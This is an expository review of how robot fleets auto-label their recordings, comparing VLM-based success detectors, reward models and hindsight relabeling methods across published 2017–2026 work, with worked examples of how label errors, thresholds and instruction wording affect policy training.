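# Errors in automatic labeling and success detection for robot fleet training data

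## How a robot fleet turns its own recordings into training labels

Automatic labeling of robot data means using software to label recordings of robots at work with whether an attempt succeeded, which task it shows, and which movements helped. Organizations that run many robots at once (a fleet) use it because recordings accumulate faster than people can watch them. The organizations then use the labels to train the next version of the model that controls the same robots, so a labeling mistake can affect the behavior of the whole fleet.

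An episode is one recorded attempt by a robot at one task. A policy is the model that chooses the robot's actions from camera images, joint positions and an instruction. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA on a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), called the backbone, and train the result to output actions. A VLM takes images or video with text and answers in text. An auto-labeler is software that attaches training labels to recordings without a person checking each one.

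Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, describe a system from the robot maker AgiBot in which 16 two-armed robots restock grocery shelves, brew tea and pack shoes. One eight-hour run produced 1,604 episodes, about one every 18 seconds. Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, used as many as 96 robots to pack phones into boxes, at two to three minutes per attempt. If no robot paused, a fleet of 96 would finish an attempt every one to two seconds. Their software passes an episode to training once it has a label, so delays in labeling slow the robots' learning.

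### One episode in the loop

Suppose an operator tells a robot to put a cup on a shelf. Cameras and joint sensors record while the policy issues commands, 30 times a second on AgiBot's machines. The gripper closes on the cup, the cup hits the edge of the shelf, the arm backs off and tries again, and after forty seconds the cup is on the shelf. The robot uploads the recorded episode. A person or an auto-labeler labels it, the training computers update the policy using the episode and older recordings, and the updated policy goes back to the robots. One cycle of deploying, collecting, labeling and training is called a retraining round.

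Rounds vary a good deal in length. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, a training method that Physical Intelligence first released in November 2025. In each round of its T-shirt experiment, four robots made 300 folding attempts before the team retrained the policy. AgiBot's system instead sends out a new policy every 50 training steps while the robots keep working.

Language models already improve through a similar loop on tasks where a program can check the answer. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that the robot version depends on a reliable check of success or failure. In simulation, the program has access to every object's position, and the survey reports that one model trained there with task success as its only reward went from 1.6 to 74.4 percent success on a set of tasks. Real-world recordings don't come with exact object positions,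 so a person or an automated system has to judge success from the images.

### The labels an episode can receive

The outcome label records whether the episode completed its task. A success detector is an auto-labeler that makes this judgment. It makes a false acceptance when it labels a failed episode "success" and a false rejection when it labels a successful episode "failure". The arm's movements are often not enough to tell whether an episode succeeded. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) compares attempts in which the robot moves in nearly the same way and only a small difference in the state of the objects separates success from failure. Its method queries a VLM for those attempts but not for attempts that differ greatly from expert behavior.

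An outcome label is also coarse. It records a single bit for forty seconds of activity, so a "failure" label doesn't show when the attempt went wrong. Yu and colleagues work around this by treating a clip of up to three seconds, ending a third of a second before the recording stops, as the likely moment of failure.

The instruction is also a label, and hindsight relabeling replaces it with one that describes what the robot did. If a robot told to "put the cup on the shelf" puts it on a tray under the shelf instead, the episode is a failure at the original instruction but a good example of "put the cup on the tray".

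An intervention occurs when a person takes control from the robot during an episode (called a disengagement in driving). The recording then needs a mark showing which actions came from the person and which came from the policy.

Progress labels follow the task moment by moment. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a robot model to predict, from the current observation *o* and the goal *g*, how many time steps remain until the robot reaches the goal. With *d*(*o*, *g*) for that prediction, the reward for an action at time *t* is

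*d*(*o*ₜ, *g*) − *d*(*o*ₜ₊₁, *g*),

the number of steps by which the action brought the goal nearer. If the estimate falls from 50 to 48 as the gripper lifts the cup, the action earns 2. If the cup then slips and the estimate jumps to 90, the next action earns −42. When the estimate drops to a very small number, the system declares success. A reward model is a learned model that scores an episode or moment by how well the task is going, and this one shows how a threshold turns such a model into a success detector.

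A value function is a model that predicts how well the rest of the episode will go from the current situation, and its prediction is called a value. Values and progress overlap. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the negative of their steps-to-go estimate is the value of the behavior in their training data if every step before the goal subtracts one point. But a value depends on who is acting. When the gripper is holding the cup by its rim just below the shelf, a skilled operator may be two seconds from success, while the current policy will probably drop the cup.

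The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's usual behavior in the same situation. For example, the value function might predict 40 more steps just before the cup hits the shelf edge. If the collision takes 5 steps and the value function then predicts another 60, the predicted total has risen from 40 steps to 65, so the movement has an advantage of −25. The retry that follows may well have a positive advantage. Both are part of a successful episode, so an outcome label alone would mark the whole episode as good.

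### What training does with the labels

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in its recordings. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect more reward, a number that scores how well the robot did, so it can also learn from failures. Offline reinforcement learning does this from stored recordings, with no new attempts during training. The harm from a wrong label depends on which of these methods uses it and where in the method it is used.

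The simplest use of these labels is to select episodes to copy. Filtered imitation trains the policy only on episodes labeled "success", so a false acceptance adds a failure to the training examples and a false rejection removes a good one. Yu and colleagues also use clips from failed episodes to search for the most similar stretches of successful episodes, which training then favors. With 16 robots on the phone-packing task, this search raised the success rate from 64.2 to 86.7 percent. But it could also amplify the effect of false acceptances. A failure mislabeled as a success would look a lot like other failures, so the search would tend to find it and the policy would copy it more often than an average episode.

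Selection also leaves much of the recording unused. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), a company article about the same 16-robot system, gives this as a reason to use reinforcement learning, which can also use failed attempts, partial progress and recoveries. In reinforcement learning, the label supplies the reward, so a false acceptance rewards the policy for a failure, and training then pushes it to repeat whatever earned that reward. The detector may also end the episode, as it does in the work of Ghasemipour and colleagues. A false acceptance then stops the robot with the cup still in the air, and a missed success lets the recording continue while the robot sits idle after finishing the task.

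Outcome labels can also train a value function. In RECAP, the training target for each moment of an episode depends on how the episode ended, so one wrong outcome label distorts every target in that episode.

RECAP then conditions the policy on advantages by giving it the label as an input. The policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" attached to each action. In deployment it always receives the positive label, so if a bad action was labeled positive in training, the policy has learned to produce it under the label it now receives. Amin and colleagues label every human correction positive, though they acknowledge that operators cannot guarantee the best possible behavior.

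Finally, labels on test episodes determine whether a new policy is kept. A labeler that is too lenient about some failure can let a worse policy replace a better one, while one that is too strict may keep an improvement from ever reaching the robots. People still label these episodes in RECAP and in AgiBot's 16-robot system.

### Random and systematic errors

The number of wrong labels is a poor guide to their effect. A random label error is one whose chance does not depend on what the robot did, given the true outcome. Write *y* for the true outcome, *ŷ* for the label and *b* for the robot's behavior. Errors are random when

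P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *y*, *b*) = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *y*).

A systematic label error occurs more often for particular behaviors, objects, views or tasks.

In a hypothetical example, a fleet records 1,000 episodes of placing a cup on a shelf, with 600 successes and 400 failures. In 50 of the failures, the robot left the cup on the very edge of the shelf, and it fell just after the recording stopped. One detector mislabels a tenth of the successes and a tenth of the failures at random, so it accepts 540 real successes and 40 failures, about 5 of which are edge placements. A second detector makes the same number of each kind of error, but all 40 failures it accepts are edge placements, because the cup is still on the shelf in the last image. Both detectors have a balanced accuracy of 0.90, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures labeled correctly (guessing scores 0.50). But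 with the second detector, filtered imitation trains the policy on eight times as many edge placements. If the policy learns to place cups that way, the next round of recordings will contain more edge placements, and the detector will accept most of those too.

An audit sample can reveal the difference, which the overall score does not show. The sample is a small set of episodes, chosen by a known rule, that people label to measure the auto-labeler's errors. It has to contain enough edge placements to show the pattern.

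### Who assigns the labels

Robots first labeled their own experience at scale in grasping, where a robot can detect on its own whether it is holding something. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites an early study with more than 800,000 grasp attempts on up to 14 robots, and another, QT-Opt, with more than 580,000. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) automated the judgment of success for 12 tasks on 7 robots. Users defined success by giving examples of the desired result, and one network then graded the final image of each episode. The system also reused episodes across tasks, so an attempt at one task could count as a success or failure at another. Sharing every episode with every task made results worse, because irrelevant episodes far outnumbered the informative failures. RoboCat (2023) learned from large-scale robot experience by imitation. The systems that have since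 replaced these start from pretrained VLAs, whereas MT-Opt learned largely from scratch, and they attempt jobs that last minutes.

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, VLAC, that automates much of the labeling. VLAC compares two images and estimates how much closer the second is to the goal. It also judges whether the task is done. With these two signals as training feedback, the success rate on four real-world tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 percent within 200 episodes. People still recorded nearly 100 demonstrations to get the policy started. In the assisted runs, they also returned the robot to positions where it kept failing and demonstrated the task when it could not find a solution.

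RECAP relies on people to label outcomes, intervene and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues list this first among its limitations, calling the system "not fully autonomous."

AgiBot's 16-robot system is harder to classify because Wang and colleagues do not state who or what assigns the success or failure label at the end of each episode during training. For the 652.5 hours of older recordings, the type of recording determines much of the labeling. Expert demonstrations count as successes, and "play" data, in which a person explores ways of failing, counts as failure. Those two types make up about 80 percent of the hours. The rule takes little effort to apply, but it would systematically mislabel play sessions that happened to end with the job done.

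In *SOP*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier AgiBot system that trained one policy on ten robots. They say explicitly that it depends on human interventions or task-specific rewards.

| System | Source of the training signal | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Opt (Kalashnikov and colleagues) | Learned success detector | Give examples of success |
| Steps-to-go (Ghasemipour and colleagues) | The robot model's own estimate | Demonstrate, watch several robots, stop bad episodes |
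| VLAC (Zhai and colleagues) | Learned critic | Demonstrate, reset, guide exploration |
| RECAP (Amin and colleagues) | Human outcome labels | Demonstrate, intervene, reset, score tests |
| SOP (Pan and colleagues) | Human interventions or task-specific rewards | Demonstrate, intervene, reset |
| Learning While Deploying (Wang and colleagues) | Outcome labels of unstated origin | Demonstrate, intervene, score tests |
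| Fleet experience (Yu and colleagues) | Human outcome labels | Demonstrate and correct at the start, then reset |

The leading published systems are thus only partly automated. The learned labelers in the table mostly judge short jobs, such as moving a bowl or pushing objects across a table. People judged jobs such as making espresso or packing a phone box, at least in the papers that identify the judge. Once the 96-robot fleet had a good starting policy, it needed no new demonstrations or corrections to raise phone-packing success from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, but operators still marked every episode as a success or a failure. Pan and colleagues propose reducing that effort with learned reward models and success detection by pretrained models, but leave both to future work.

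## Judging whether an episode succeeded

A success detector could take over the marking that operators did in the 96-robot phone-packing fleet. Its developers must choose which images to give it, whether it outputs a yes/no answer or a graded score, which model to build it on, and the minimum score that counts as success. Several groups tested these choices in 2026. The best detectors get over 90% of labels right on some sets of recordings but do little better than guessing on others.

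### Choosing the images

The smallest input is the last frame, which is all that MT-Opt used. One frame is enough to show a cup on a shelf, but a stirred pot may look the same as an untouched one. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents a detector, released in October 2026, that takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. Chen tested how much the earlier frames help, using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. On 459 episodes from robots and laboratories outside RoboJev's robot training data, ROC-AUC was 0.890 with ten frames and 0.776 with only the final one.

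Even with the extra frames, RoboJev needs about a quarter of a second per episode on one data-center GPU, not counting the time to fetch and decode video, so it could keep up with the phone-packing fleet. But ten frames can still miss a brief event such as a spill.

A second camera can show what the first one misses, but this only helps if the model reconciles the two views. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes an episode in which a gripper never closed on some grapes. From one camera the grapes appear to be between the jaws, while two other cameras show them still on the table. The model received all three views and labeled the episode a success.

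Some recordings don't show whether the robot succeeded. For one of Chen's tests, a person labeled 200 public robot videos and marked 65 as unclear. A detector that can only output "success" or "failure" will label such episodes anyway, so a fleet needs a third category for them or a rule for leaving them out of training.

### From an answer to a score

The simplest detector asks a VLM whether the robot completed the task and uses its written answer. With only that answer, the fleet's operators can't make the detector stricter or more lenient. But a VLM writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software can use those probabilities directly.

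Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, do this without training anything. Their prompt contains the video, a statement that it shows a robot completing the given task, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. The score after *t* frames is

*r*ₜ = log *p*("True" | frames 1 to *t*, instruction).

The score is −0.22 if the model gives "True" a probability of 0.8, and −3.0 if the probability is 0.05. Calculating the score for longer and longer stretches of the video gives a progress curve.

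The score depends on the instruction. For 150 successful episodes, it averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks. But −1.68 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.19, so the score is useful for ranking episodes, not as the chance that the robot succeeded. Chen and colleagues also tried scoring the probability of the instruction's own words, which worked less well, perhaps because the word "apple" becomes likely whenever an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

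The method detects success by adding two scores, each standardized across the episodes under test. The first uses the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" at points sampled from the video. It is the average difference over the last three points minus the average over the first three. The second score compares "Yes" with "No" after a direct question about the whole video. On 279 episodes, 129 of them failures, the combined score reached an ROC-AUC of 0.965 with a 32-billion-parameter model.

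Standardizing makes an episode's score depend on the other episodes in the batch, so the same recording would score lower among successes than among failures. A fleet operator would need to fix the mean and standard deviation before using the method. The operator would also need to settle the prompt's format. When Chen and colleagues put the prompt in the usual chat format, the rank correlation between score and elapsed time in successful episodes fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for one model.

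Another option is to train a model to output a grade. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared grades with yes-or-no labels in simulation. The team trained VLMs to predict plain success, continuous progress or progress on a five-point scale, then used the predictions as rewards for reinforcement learning. Policies learned almost as fast from either kind of predicted progress as from the true outcome, and considerably more slowly from predicted success. The team chose the five-point scale because people can apply it more consistently than a continuous one. Filtered imitation still needs a cutoff, though, and it isn't obvious whether a 4, which means the robot missed one minor requirement, should count as a success.

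### Training on failures

Most public robot recordings are successful demonstrations, which leaves a detector with few failures to learn from. Lee and colleagues created failure examples from successful recordings in two ways. They paired videos with different instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success at "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure at "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction. A VLM then checked every example against the five-step scale and discarded those that didn't fit. Together with about 7,300 episodes that people had scored during real policy tests, this gave 45,072 training examples.

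On a human-checked test set of 2,831 episodes, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.89 for the model it was built on. The test set contains many failures constructed in the same way as those in the training data. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model without constructed failures, its average error on the whole test set rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on the 1,000 test episodes with natural outcomes stayed at about 0.80. They conclude that a general detector needs the variety that constructed failures provide, but these results could also mean that the model mostly learned to recognize constructed failures.

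Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, found a way to use real failures that nobody has graded. Their model receives an instruction and two videos and learns to predict which video carries out the instruction better. For the first video, it also learns to predict how far the task has progressed at each frame and whether it is complete. Training minimizes the sum of the three errors:

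*L* = *L*(preference) + *L*(progress) + *L*(success).

In an expert demonstration of *T* frames, the progress target at frame *t* is *t*/*T*. A failed attempt has no such target, since progress may rise and fall, but it can still be ranked below a demonstration. Some training pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain videos of two different tasks, only one of which fits the instruction. A third kind pairs a demonstration with a copy in which part of the video runs backward, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

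The comparisons helped the model tell good attempts from bad ones. Liang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, roughly the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. On new scenes, tau was 0.31 for a model trained only on progress, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed recordings added too. RoboReward's larger model reached 0.47. The correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. Evidently a model can do very well on this popular measure of reward models and still be poor at recognizing failure.

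Robometer's results as a failure detector are harder to judge because 70 of the 100 test episodes were failures. Its F1 score averaged 0.81 over seven tasks, ranging from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana. F1 combines the share of flagged episodes that are failures with the share of failures that are flagged. If it was calculated for failures, as is usual, a detector that flagged every episode would score about 0.82 on the pooled set.

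### How detectors do across many sources

FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues released in September 2026, tests detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 simulated. Three quarters of the failures are unintentional errors by the robot or its operator, and most of the others are staged mistakes or altered recordings. The labels come from whoever collected each source. The FailBench team inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced those with wrong or ambiguous labels.

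The 13 detectors tested were six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for robot work in general, and five trained specifically to detect failures. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77 over the 13 sources that include both successes and failures. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.69.

The scores behind those averages vary widely between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on a set of staged mistakes in grasping and positioning objects. It scored 0.60 on contact-rich assembly, where a robot aligns, twists and pushes parts on a standard task board. No detector scored higher on assembly, and the average was 0.52.

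Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the difference to the visual evidence that each task requires. Detectors do well when the outcome depends on which object moved and badly when it depends on whether two parts made contact. In an image, a peg that stops just short of its hole may differ from a seated one by a few dozen pixels. The scores fit this explanation, but the team examined only a small share of the errors and has not yet sorted the benchmark by type of failure. Some of the robots also recorded force or sound, which might show whether the parts made contact, but none of the 13 detectors used either.

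#### A bias toward success

When the evidence was ambiguous, Gemma-4-31B tended to label the attempt a success. Its written reasoning often mentioned the doubtful detail but then disregarded it. On one failed attempt to stack objects, the reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another episode, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, since wrong answers averaged 1,868 characters of reasoning and right answers averaged 1,464. This analysis covers one model and followed no fixed procedure, so it is better evidence of how such errors arise than of how common they are.

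Lee and colleagues found similar mistakes in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for reasoning about robot tasks. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt to open a drawer, though the drawer stayed closed. When asked to describe the video, it described the gripper grasping the handle and pulling. It also gave 5 out of 5 for putting a toy monkey on a towel, though the last frame shows the monkey hovering above the towel. The model made the opposite mistake too, giving 2 out of 5 when the robot did open the drawer.

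Other detectors tend to label successes as failures. RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialist models in FailBench, did this for 28 of 30 successes in recordings from its developers' own collection. Its published accuracy of 80.6 percent comes from a test set in which almost 80 percent of the episodes were failures, so labeling every episode a failure would have scored about as well.

For a fleet, a bias toward labeling episodes as successes is more dangerous than a bias toward labeling them as failures when the errors are concentrated on near misses, such as cups left on the edge of a shelf. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may learn to produce near misses because they are rewarded as successes.

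#### Cropping the picture

Cropping the video might help when the detail that decides success is only a few dozen pixels wide. Navasardyan and colleagues gave a VLM four frames and the instruction and had it draw a box around the region that would show whether the robot had succeeded. They cropped video from fixed cameras to that box, left video from moving cameras uncropped, and ran the detector as before. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 labels but made 160 correct ones wrong.

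Cropping gained 10.7 points on one simulated source with a wide view of the workspace, but lost 4 points or more on two real-robot sources. Contact-rich assembly stayed below 0.60 with Gemini. With Gemma-4-31B, blacking out everything outside the box instead brought assembly to 0.65, the best result in any of these experiments. Cropping is easy enough to be worth trying, but it doesn't make contact visible.

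#### Why 0.965 and 0.77 can both be right

TOPReward's ROC-AUC of 0.965 can't be compared directly with FailBench's balanced accuracy of 0.77, because ROC-AUC depends only on the ordering of the scores, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. If the scores of successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width, an ROC-AUC of 0.965 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of 0.90 at the best threshold.

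The remaining difference is expected from FailBench's results. Chen and colleagues tested success detection on one type of robot in one collection, and several FailBench detectors also reach about 0.90 on their best source. Robometer's performance varied considerably between collections. Its smaller published model had an ROC-AUC of 0.930 on TOPReward's test episodes, but Chen and colleagues measured 0.777 on another set of recordings from the same family of low-cost arms.

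### General model or specialist

FailBench also compared each specialist with the general model it was built on, using the same prompt and images.

| Specialist | Built on | Specialist's mean balanced accuracy | Base model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
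| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five specialist models scored below their base models, though the gap is negligible for Guardian and FailSense. Specialist training helped Guardian on two sources from its own developers, where it beat its base model by a wide margin (0.85 to 0.56 on one of them). On the other 11 sources, Guardian scored 0.60 and its base model 0.64.

RoboJev, too, outperformed its base model mainly on robots and tasks it had been trained on. Chen trained it on 52,598 episodes, including some from the SO-101 arms used in one of the tests. On 268 new episodes from those arms, it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent, compared with 88.1 percent for the base model given the same images. On 459 episodes from unfamiliar robots and laboratories, it scored 78.2 percent and the base model 79.4 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful. On the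 SO-101 arms, its advantage was only about one percentage point for two tasks that Chen had kept out of the robot training data.

Chen tested general-purpose models current in October 2026, which are newer than those in FailBench. With only four frames per episode, GPT-6 Astra, which also helped label RoboJev's training data, scored 93.3 percent on the SO-101 episodes and 77.8 percent on the set unfamiliar to RoboJev. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 91.9 to 73.9 percent. Chen gave neither model special training on the SO-101 arms, yet both dropped by about as much as RoboJev did. The second set must therefore be harder to judge, and RoboJev's familiarity with the first explains only part of its drop. Chen did not run the newer models on FailBench's assembly episodes.

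This is somewhat encouraging for fleet operators, who know which robot and cameras they use. Training a model on labeled episodes from that robot seems to improve its score by several points. A specialist model that someone else trained on other robots probably isn't a better choice than a strong general model.

### The wording of the instruction

The instruction is part of the detector's input, and rewording it without changing its meaning can reverse the label. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) paired 2,390 real-robot recordings with 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. They discarded a rewording if any of three language models found a difference in meaning. In their opening example, where the task is to put a radish in a pink bowl, a model gives the same video opposite scores, 1 and 5, depending on whether the instruction starts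 with "Pick radish, then" or "After picking radish".

GPT-5.1 gave 15 percent of recordings a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another when the rewordings only swapped synonyms. The share rose to 30 percent when the rewordings described the desired result in place of the action, or the reverse. In that harder condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both failing and passing scores to 61 percent of recordings. These figures count a recording if any two of its wordings led to opposite judgments. A single rewording in the harder condition reversed GPT-5.1's original judgment about 10 percent of the time.

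The two RoboReward models contradicted themselves much less often, at 3 to 11 percent. Familiarity may explain some of this, because Jeung and colleagues built their test from RoboReward's own benchmark. They also tried averaging the scores over several rewordings, which reduced the contradictions but did not remove them, and every extra wording requires another query. Their other remedy was to train the model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across wordings. For a small Qwen model, this cut contradictions from 20 to 6 percent on the hardest rewordings. But the smaller RoboReward model, which starts from a Qwen model of the same size, was at 9 percent without the penalty, so ordinary training on graded recordings probably accounts for most of the reduction.

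If a fleet uses one fixed wording for each task, nobody would see the detector's scores flip between wordings. The detector would be too strict or too lenient on a task, which is a systematic label error. Testing a few rewordings on episodes that people have already labeled would expose the problem.

### The threshold and the success rate

A detector can rank episodes well and still label them badly if its threshold is wrong. On Chen's unfamiliar robots, Robometer had an ROC-AUC of 0.818 but a balanced accuracy of only 59.8 percent at the standard threshold of 0.5. Under the bell-curve assumption, the best threshold would have given about 74 percent. RoboJev's probabilities differed from the actual success rate by about 3 percentage points on the SO-101 arms and 15 on the unfamiliar robots, where they were often too low. A threshold chosen on the SO-101 arms would therefore reject too many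 successes on the unfamiliar robots.

Even with a fixed threshold and fixed error rates, the quality of the labels depends on how often the robots succeed. Consider a hypothetical detector that accepts 85 percent of successes and 31 percent of failures. Its balanced accuracy is (0.85 + 0.69) / 2 = 0.77, the same as the best FailBench score. If a share *p* of all episodes are successes, the share of accepted episodes that are real successes is

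0.85*p* / (0.85*p* + 0.31(1 − *p*)).

For 1,000 episodes from a weak policy and 1,000 from a strong one, the results are as follows.

| | 30% true success | 90% true success |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 255 of 300 | 765 of 900 |
| Failures accepted | 217 of 700 | 31 of 100 |
| Total accepted | 472 | 796 |
| Real successes among accepted episodes | 54% | 96% |
| Real successes among rejected episodes | 9% | 66% |

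With the weak policy, almost half the episodes copied by filtered imitation are failures, down from 70 percent in the unfiltered recordings. With the strong policy, nearly all the accepted episodes are successes, but 90 percent were successes before filtering, and the detector discards 135 successes to remove 69 failures.

The rejected episodes become the bigger problem at that point, because most of them are successes. A training method that uses them as examples of what to avoid would mostly be penalizing successful behavior. The fleet's operators could lower the threshold as the policy improves, or have people review the rejected episodes, since there are only 204.

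### What to measure before adopting a detector

A published average doesn't show whether a detector will work on a particular fleet, so the operator should have people label a set of the fleet's own episodes and run the detector on them with the cameras, instructions and threshold it will use in practice. The operator should count false acceptances and false rejections separately, because a lenient detector and a strict one can have the same balanced accuracy.

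The counts should also be separate for each task. RoboReward's larger model was off by an average of 0.10 points on one set of pick-and-place recordings and by 1.39 points on a set of recordings of two arms handling a towel.

Failures within a task need to be sorted by type (wrong object, dropped object, near miss, incomplete contact). A detector that catches every wrong object but accepts every half-inserted plug as a success may have a respectable overall score, which will depend mainly on which failure the current policy makes more often. Each type therefore needs enough examples to measure the detector's accuracy on it, even if that type is rare in the fleet's recordings.

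Finally, the operator should compare camera positions, including what happens when the arm blocks the view. If people can't determine the outcome from the same images either, the operator should improve the view or add another sensor before trying to improve the model.

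## Rewriting the instruction to match what the robot did

Hindsight relabeling lets a fleet learn from failed attempts that it would otherwise throw away. But the software has to work out what the robot did, which is harder than checking whether it did one particular thing.

### When the goal is a position

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique for goals that a computer can compute from the final state. The paper compares it to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. In one of the simulated tasks, a robot arm pushes a box toward a target. The software stores each attempt twice, once with the original target and once with the box's final position as the target, so the second copy is always a success.

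Each goal *g* has a test *f*(*g*, *s*), which equals 1 if the state *s* satisfies the goal. The method needs a function *m* that turns any state into a goal satisfied by that state:

*f*(*m*(*s*), *s*) = 1 for every *s*.

For the box, *m*(*s*) is just the box's position.

No such function exists for instructions in ordinary language. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) gives the example of a robot that is told to "reach the green cube" and reaches the blue one. The paper's simulator can supply the correct instruction because it detects collisions and has a record of every object's color and shape, but a fleet has only recordings. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single state can also satisfy many instructions, such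 as "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". In practice a VLM has to guess *m*(*s*) from images, and the guess can be wrong.

### From a failed attempt to a training example

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2026) relabels failures while the policy is still training. In one task, "put the green container in the bowl", the untrained policy often picks up some tape instead.

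They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes several attempts at one instruction and compares their rewards. The advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) / (*σ* + *δ*),

where *R*ᵢ is its reward, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *δ* is a small constant. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The attempts may still differ in how well they carry out some other instruction. The procedure for finding one is as follows.

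1. The software picks a failed attempt at random from a group whose average reward is below 0.8.
2. A VLM receives the video, a list of the objects in the scene, and the original instruction with a warning that the robot may have done something else. If the gripper touched nothing, the VLM answers "Nothing" and the software skips the group.
3. Otherwise, the VLM writes one instruction of fewer than 20 words, such as "put the tape in the bowl".
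4. In a separate query, the VLM judges whether each attempt in the group completed the new instruction. The answers "yes", "no" and "unsure" become rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5.
5. The policy trains on the group under both instructions, with a cap on how much the relabeled copy can contribute.

Step 4 is success detection with a new instruction, so it can fail in the same ways as any success detection. The same VLM also both writes the label and checks it, so it may repeat its own mistake.

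Training must also correct for the robot having chosen its actions under a different instruction. The exact correction multiplies together the probability ratios for every step up to the current one, but in Xu and colleagues' recordings the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², too small to be usable. Xu and colleagues instead use only the current step's ratio, which introduces some bias but keeps training stable.

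### Choosing from a list or writing freely

Earlier systems often chose the new instruction from a list. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes DIAL, which relabeled 80,000 demonstrations recorded in an office kitchen. People described 2,800 of them, and the team used those descriptions to tune CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. CLIP then compared the first and last frames of each demonstration with 18,719 candidate instructions.

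Some candidate always scores highest, even if none is right. Xiao and colleagues therefore also tried a minimum confidence, below which an episode gets no new label. They tested the resulting policies on instructions not in the training data.

| Relabeling rule | New labels | Labels correct | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relabeling | 0 | n/a | 42.5% |
| Ten best candidates | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
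| Best candidate | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Confidence of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Confidence of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

Adding ten labels per episode was worse than adding none. The last two rows of the table differ by only three of 80 test attempts, which is too few to show how strict the rule should be.

Sumers and colleagues tested free-form descriptions in a simulated house, where an agent had to lift one of ten objects. A VLM named the object in the last image of each episode, and the agent trained on those names. When the team asked the VLM an open question, 54.7 percent of the labels contained the right name, and the agent lifted the requested object 64.4 percent of the time. When the team first showed the VLM examples of all ten objects and their names, 77.2 percent of the labels were right, but the agent's success rate fell to 52.9 percent.

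Many of the free descriptions had used words that no instruction contained, such as "ping pong paddle" for the racket, and these did little harm. After seeing the examples, the VLM instead guessed one of the ten names when it was unsure, so a wrong label usually gave one object the name of another. Sumers and colleagues found that success depended much more on precision, the share of correct labels among those that name any of the ten objects, than on overall accuracy. A limited vocabulary works well as long as the labeler can decline to answer. Discarding the least confident half of the labels raised the agent's success from 52.9 to 78.6 percent, better than either method achieved with all its labels.

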